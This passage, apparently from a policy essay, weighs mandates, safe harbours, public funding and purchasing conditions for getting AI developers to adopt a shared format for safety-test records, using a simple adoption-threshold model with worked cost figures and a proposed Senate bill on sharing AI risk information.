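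Some people object that AI safety methods are too immature to standardise. Farrell and Saloner's work partly supports this objection, because once many companies use a format, each may hesitate to switch to a better one. Version numbers reduce the problem. Suppose version 2 of a fraud-test schema adds the number of attempts per request. Software can convert old records by entering "unknown" in the new field, and developers can still change the test itself. But every new version costs money, so monthly updates could discourage companies from using the format.

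The burden on small developers is easier to reduce. A yearly cost of $30,000 is 3% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million, but 0.0003% for one that earns $10 billion. Free converters can remove much of that cost if the small company uses a common harness. A small company may also gain more from a shared format than a large one does, as in Katz and Shapiro's model, because customers who have never heard of the company could check its results. Present arrangements also disadvantage small companies. Just Security points out that the Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members.

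Box-ticking is the most serious objection, and P3P's false privacy policies show that it can happen. A short list of required fields gives companies less reason to invent answers, especially if "unknown" is allowed, but removing fields makes the records less useful. Suppose a minimal format reduces the cost in the earlier example from $50,000 to $26,000, and the benefit per other adopter from $5,000 to $2,000. The critical number falls from 6 to 3, so the format spreads more easily, but if all 12 developers adopt it, each gains $16,000 instead of $25,000. If the benefit fell to $800, the critical number would rise to 7.5, and the minimal format would be harder to start than the full one.

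### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect in the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Adds a penalty for staying out | Needs an agency that can check the records |
| Safe harbour | Lowers the cost by reducing legal risk | Doesn't help a company that fears comparison |
| Public funding | Lowers the cost through free tools and upkeep | Can produce a good format that few use |
| Purchasing conditions | Raise the private benefit | Each buyer may ask for a different format |

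A mandate can overcome the conflict between Northlake and Plover's developer because both must adopt the common format, but its force depends on the agency behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposal for compulsory government tests before a model's release. Under that proposal, the government's evaluator couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline. A duty to file safety records could be just as weak if nobody had time to read them. Correcting a bad field in a statute would also be slow, so a law should require the information and leave the layout to a specification that people can update.

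The main proposal for a safe harbour is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would let companies exchange information about certain AI risks without breaking competition law. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Those that received information would need internal controls on its use. The bill's protection for information sharing would not cover exchanging prices.

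The bill covers severe dangers such as weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human control, so Northlake's fraud results and Heron's dead helpline number would probably fall outside it. A shared record could also lose protection if Northlake used it mainly to win customers. The bill deals only with competition law, so it wouldn't protect Northlake from a customer who sued over harm. That limit has an advantage because it leaves liability in place, and the Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, as an important backstop.

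This approach has a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014, the US competition authorities stated that competition law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of threat information, and Congress passed a safe harbour 20 months later. Just Security argues that the safe harbour may have changed little about what was legal, but made companies much more certain of it. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the new bill after its introduction on 23 July.

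Public funding could be surprisingly cheap if the main problem is that nobody wants to go first. In the original example, the first adopter loses $30,000 a year, the second $25,000, and so on down to $5,000 for the sixth. Covering those losses for a year would cost

30,000 + 25,000 + 20,000 + 15,000 + 10,000 + 5,000 = $105,000

The seventh developer to join would break even without the subsidy, and the eighth would gain. If everyone joined, the subsidy could end, although somebody would still have to pay for upkeep. The subsidy wouldn't persuade Plover's developer to publish its 12% unless it also covered the developer's lost business.

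Purchasing conditions seem the best way to get test results into a common format, because they reward companies that publish and don't require a new law. They work only if buyers ask for the same thing, and ten banks with ten different schemas would make the problem worse. If a government department and a few large banks all accepted one existing format, that might be enough to start its adoption. These buyers could require the score, the counts, the model version and the filter setting, and accept "unknown" only with an explanation. A narrow legal safe harbour would do more for confidential flaw and incident reports, since lawyers are more likely than customers to decide whether a company sends them.
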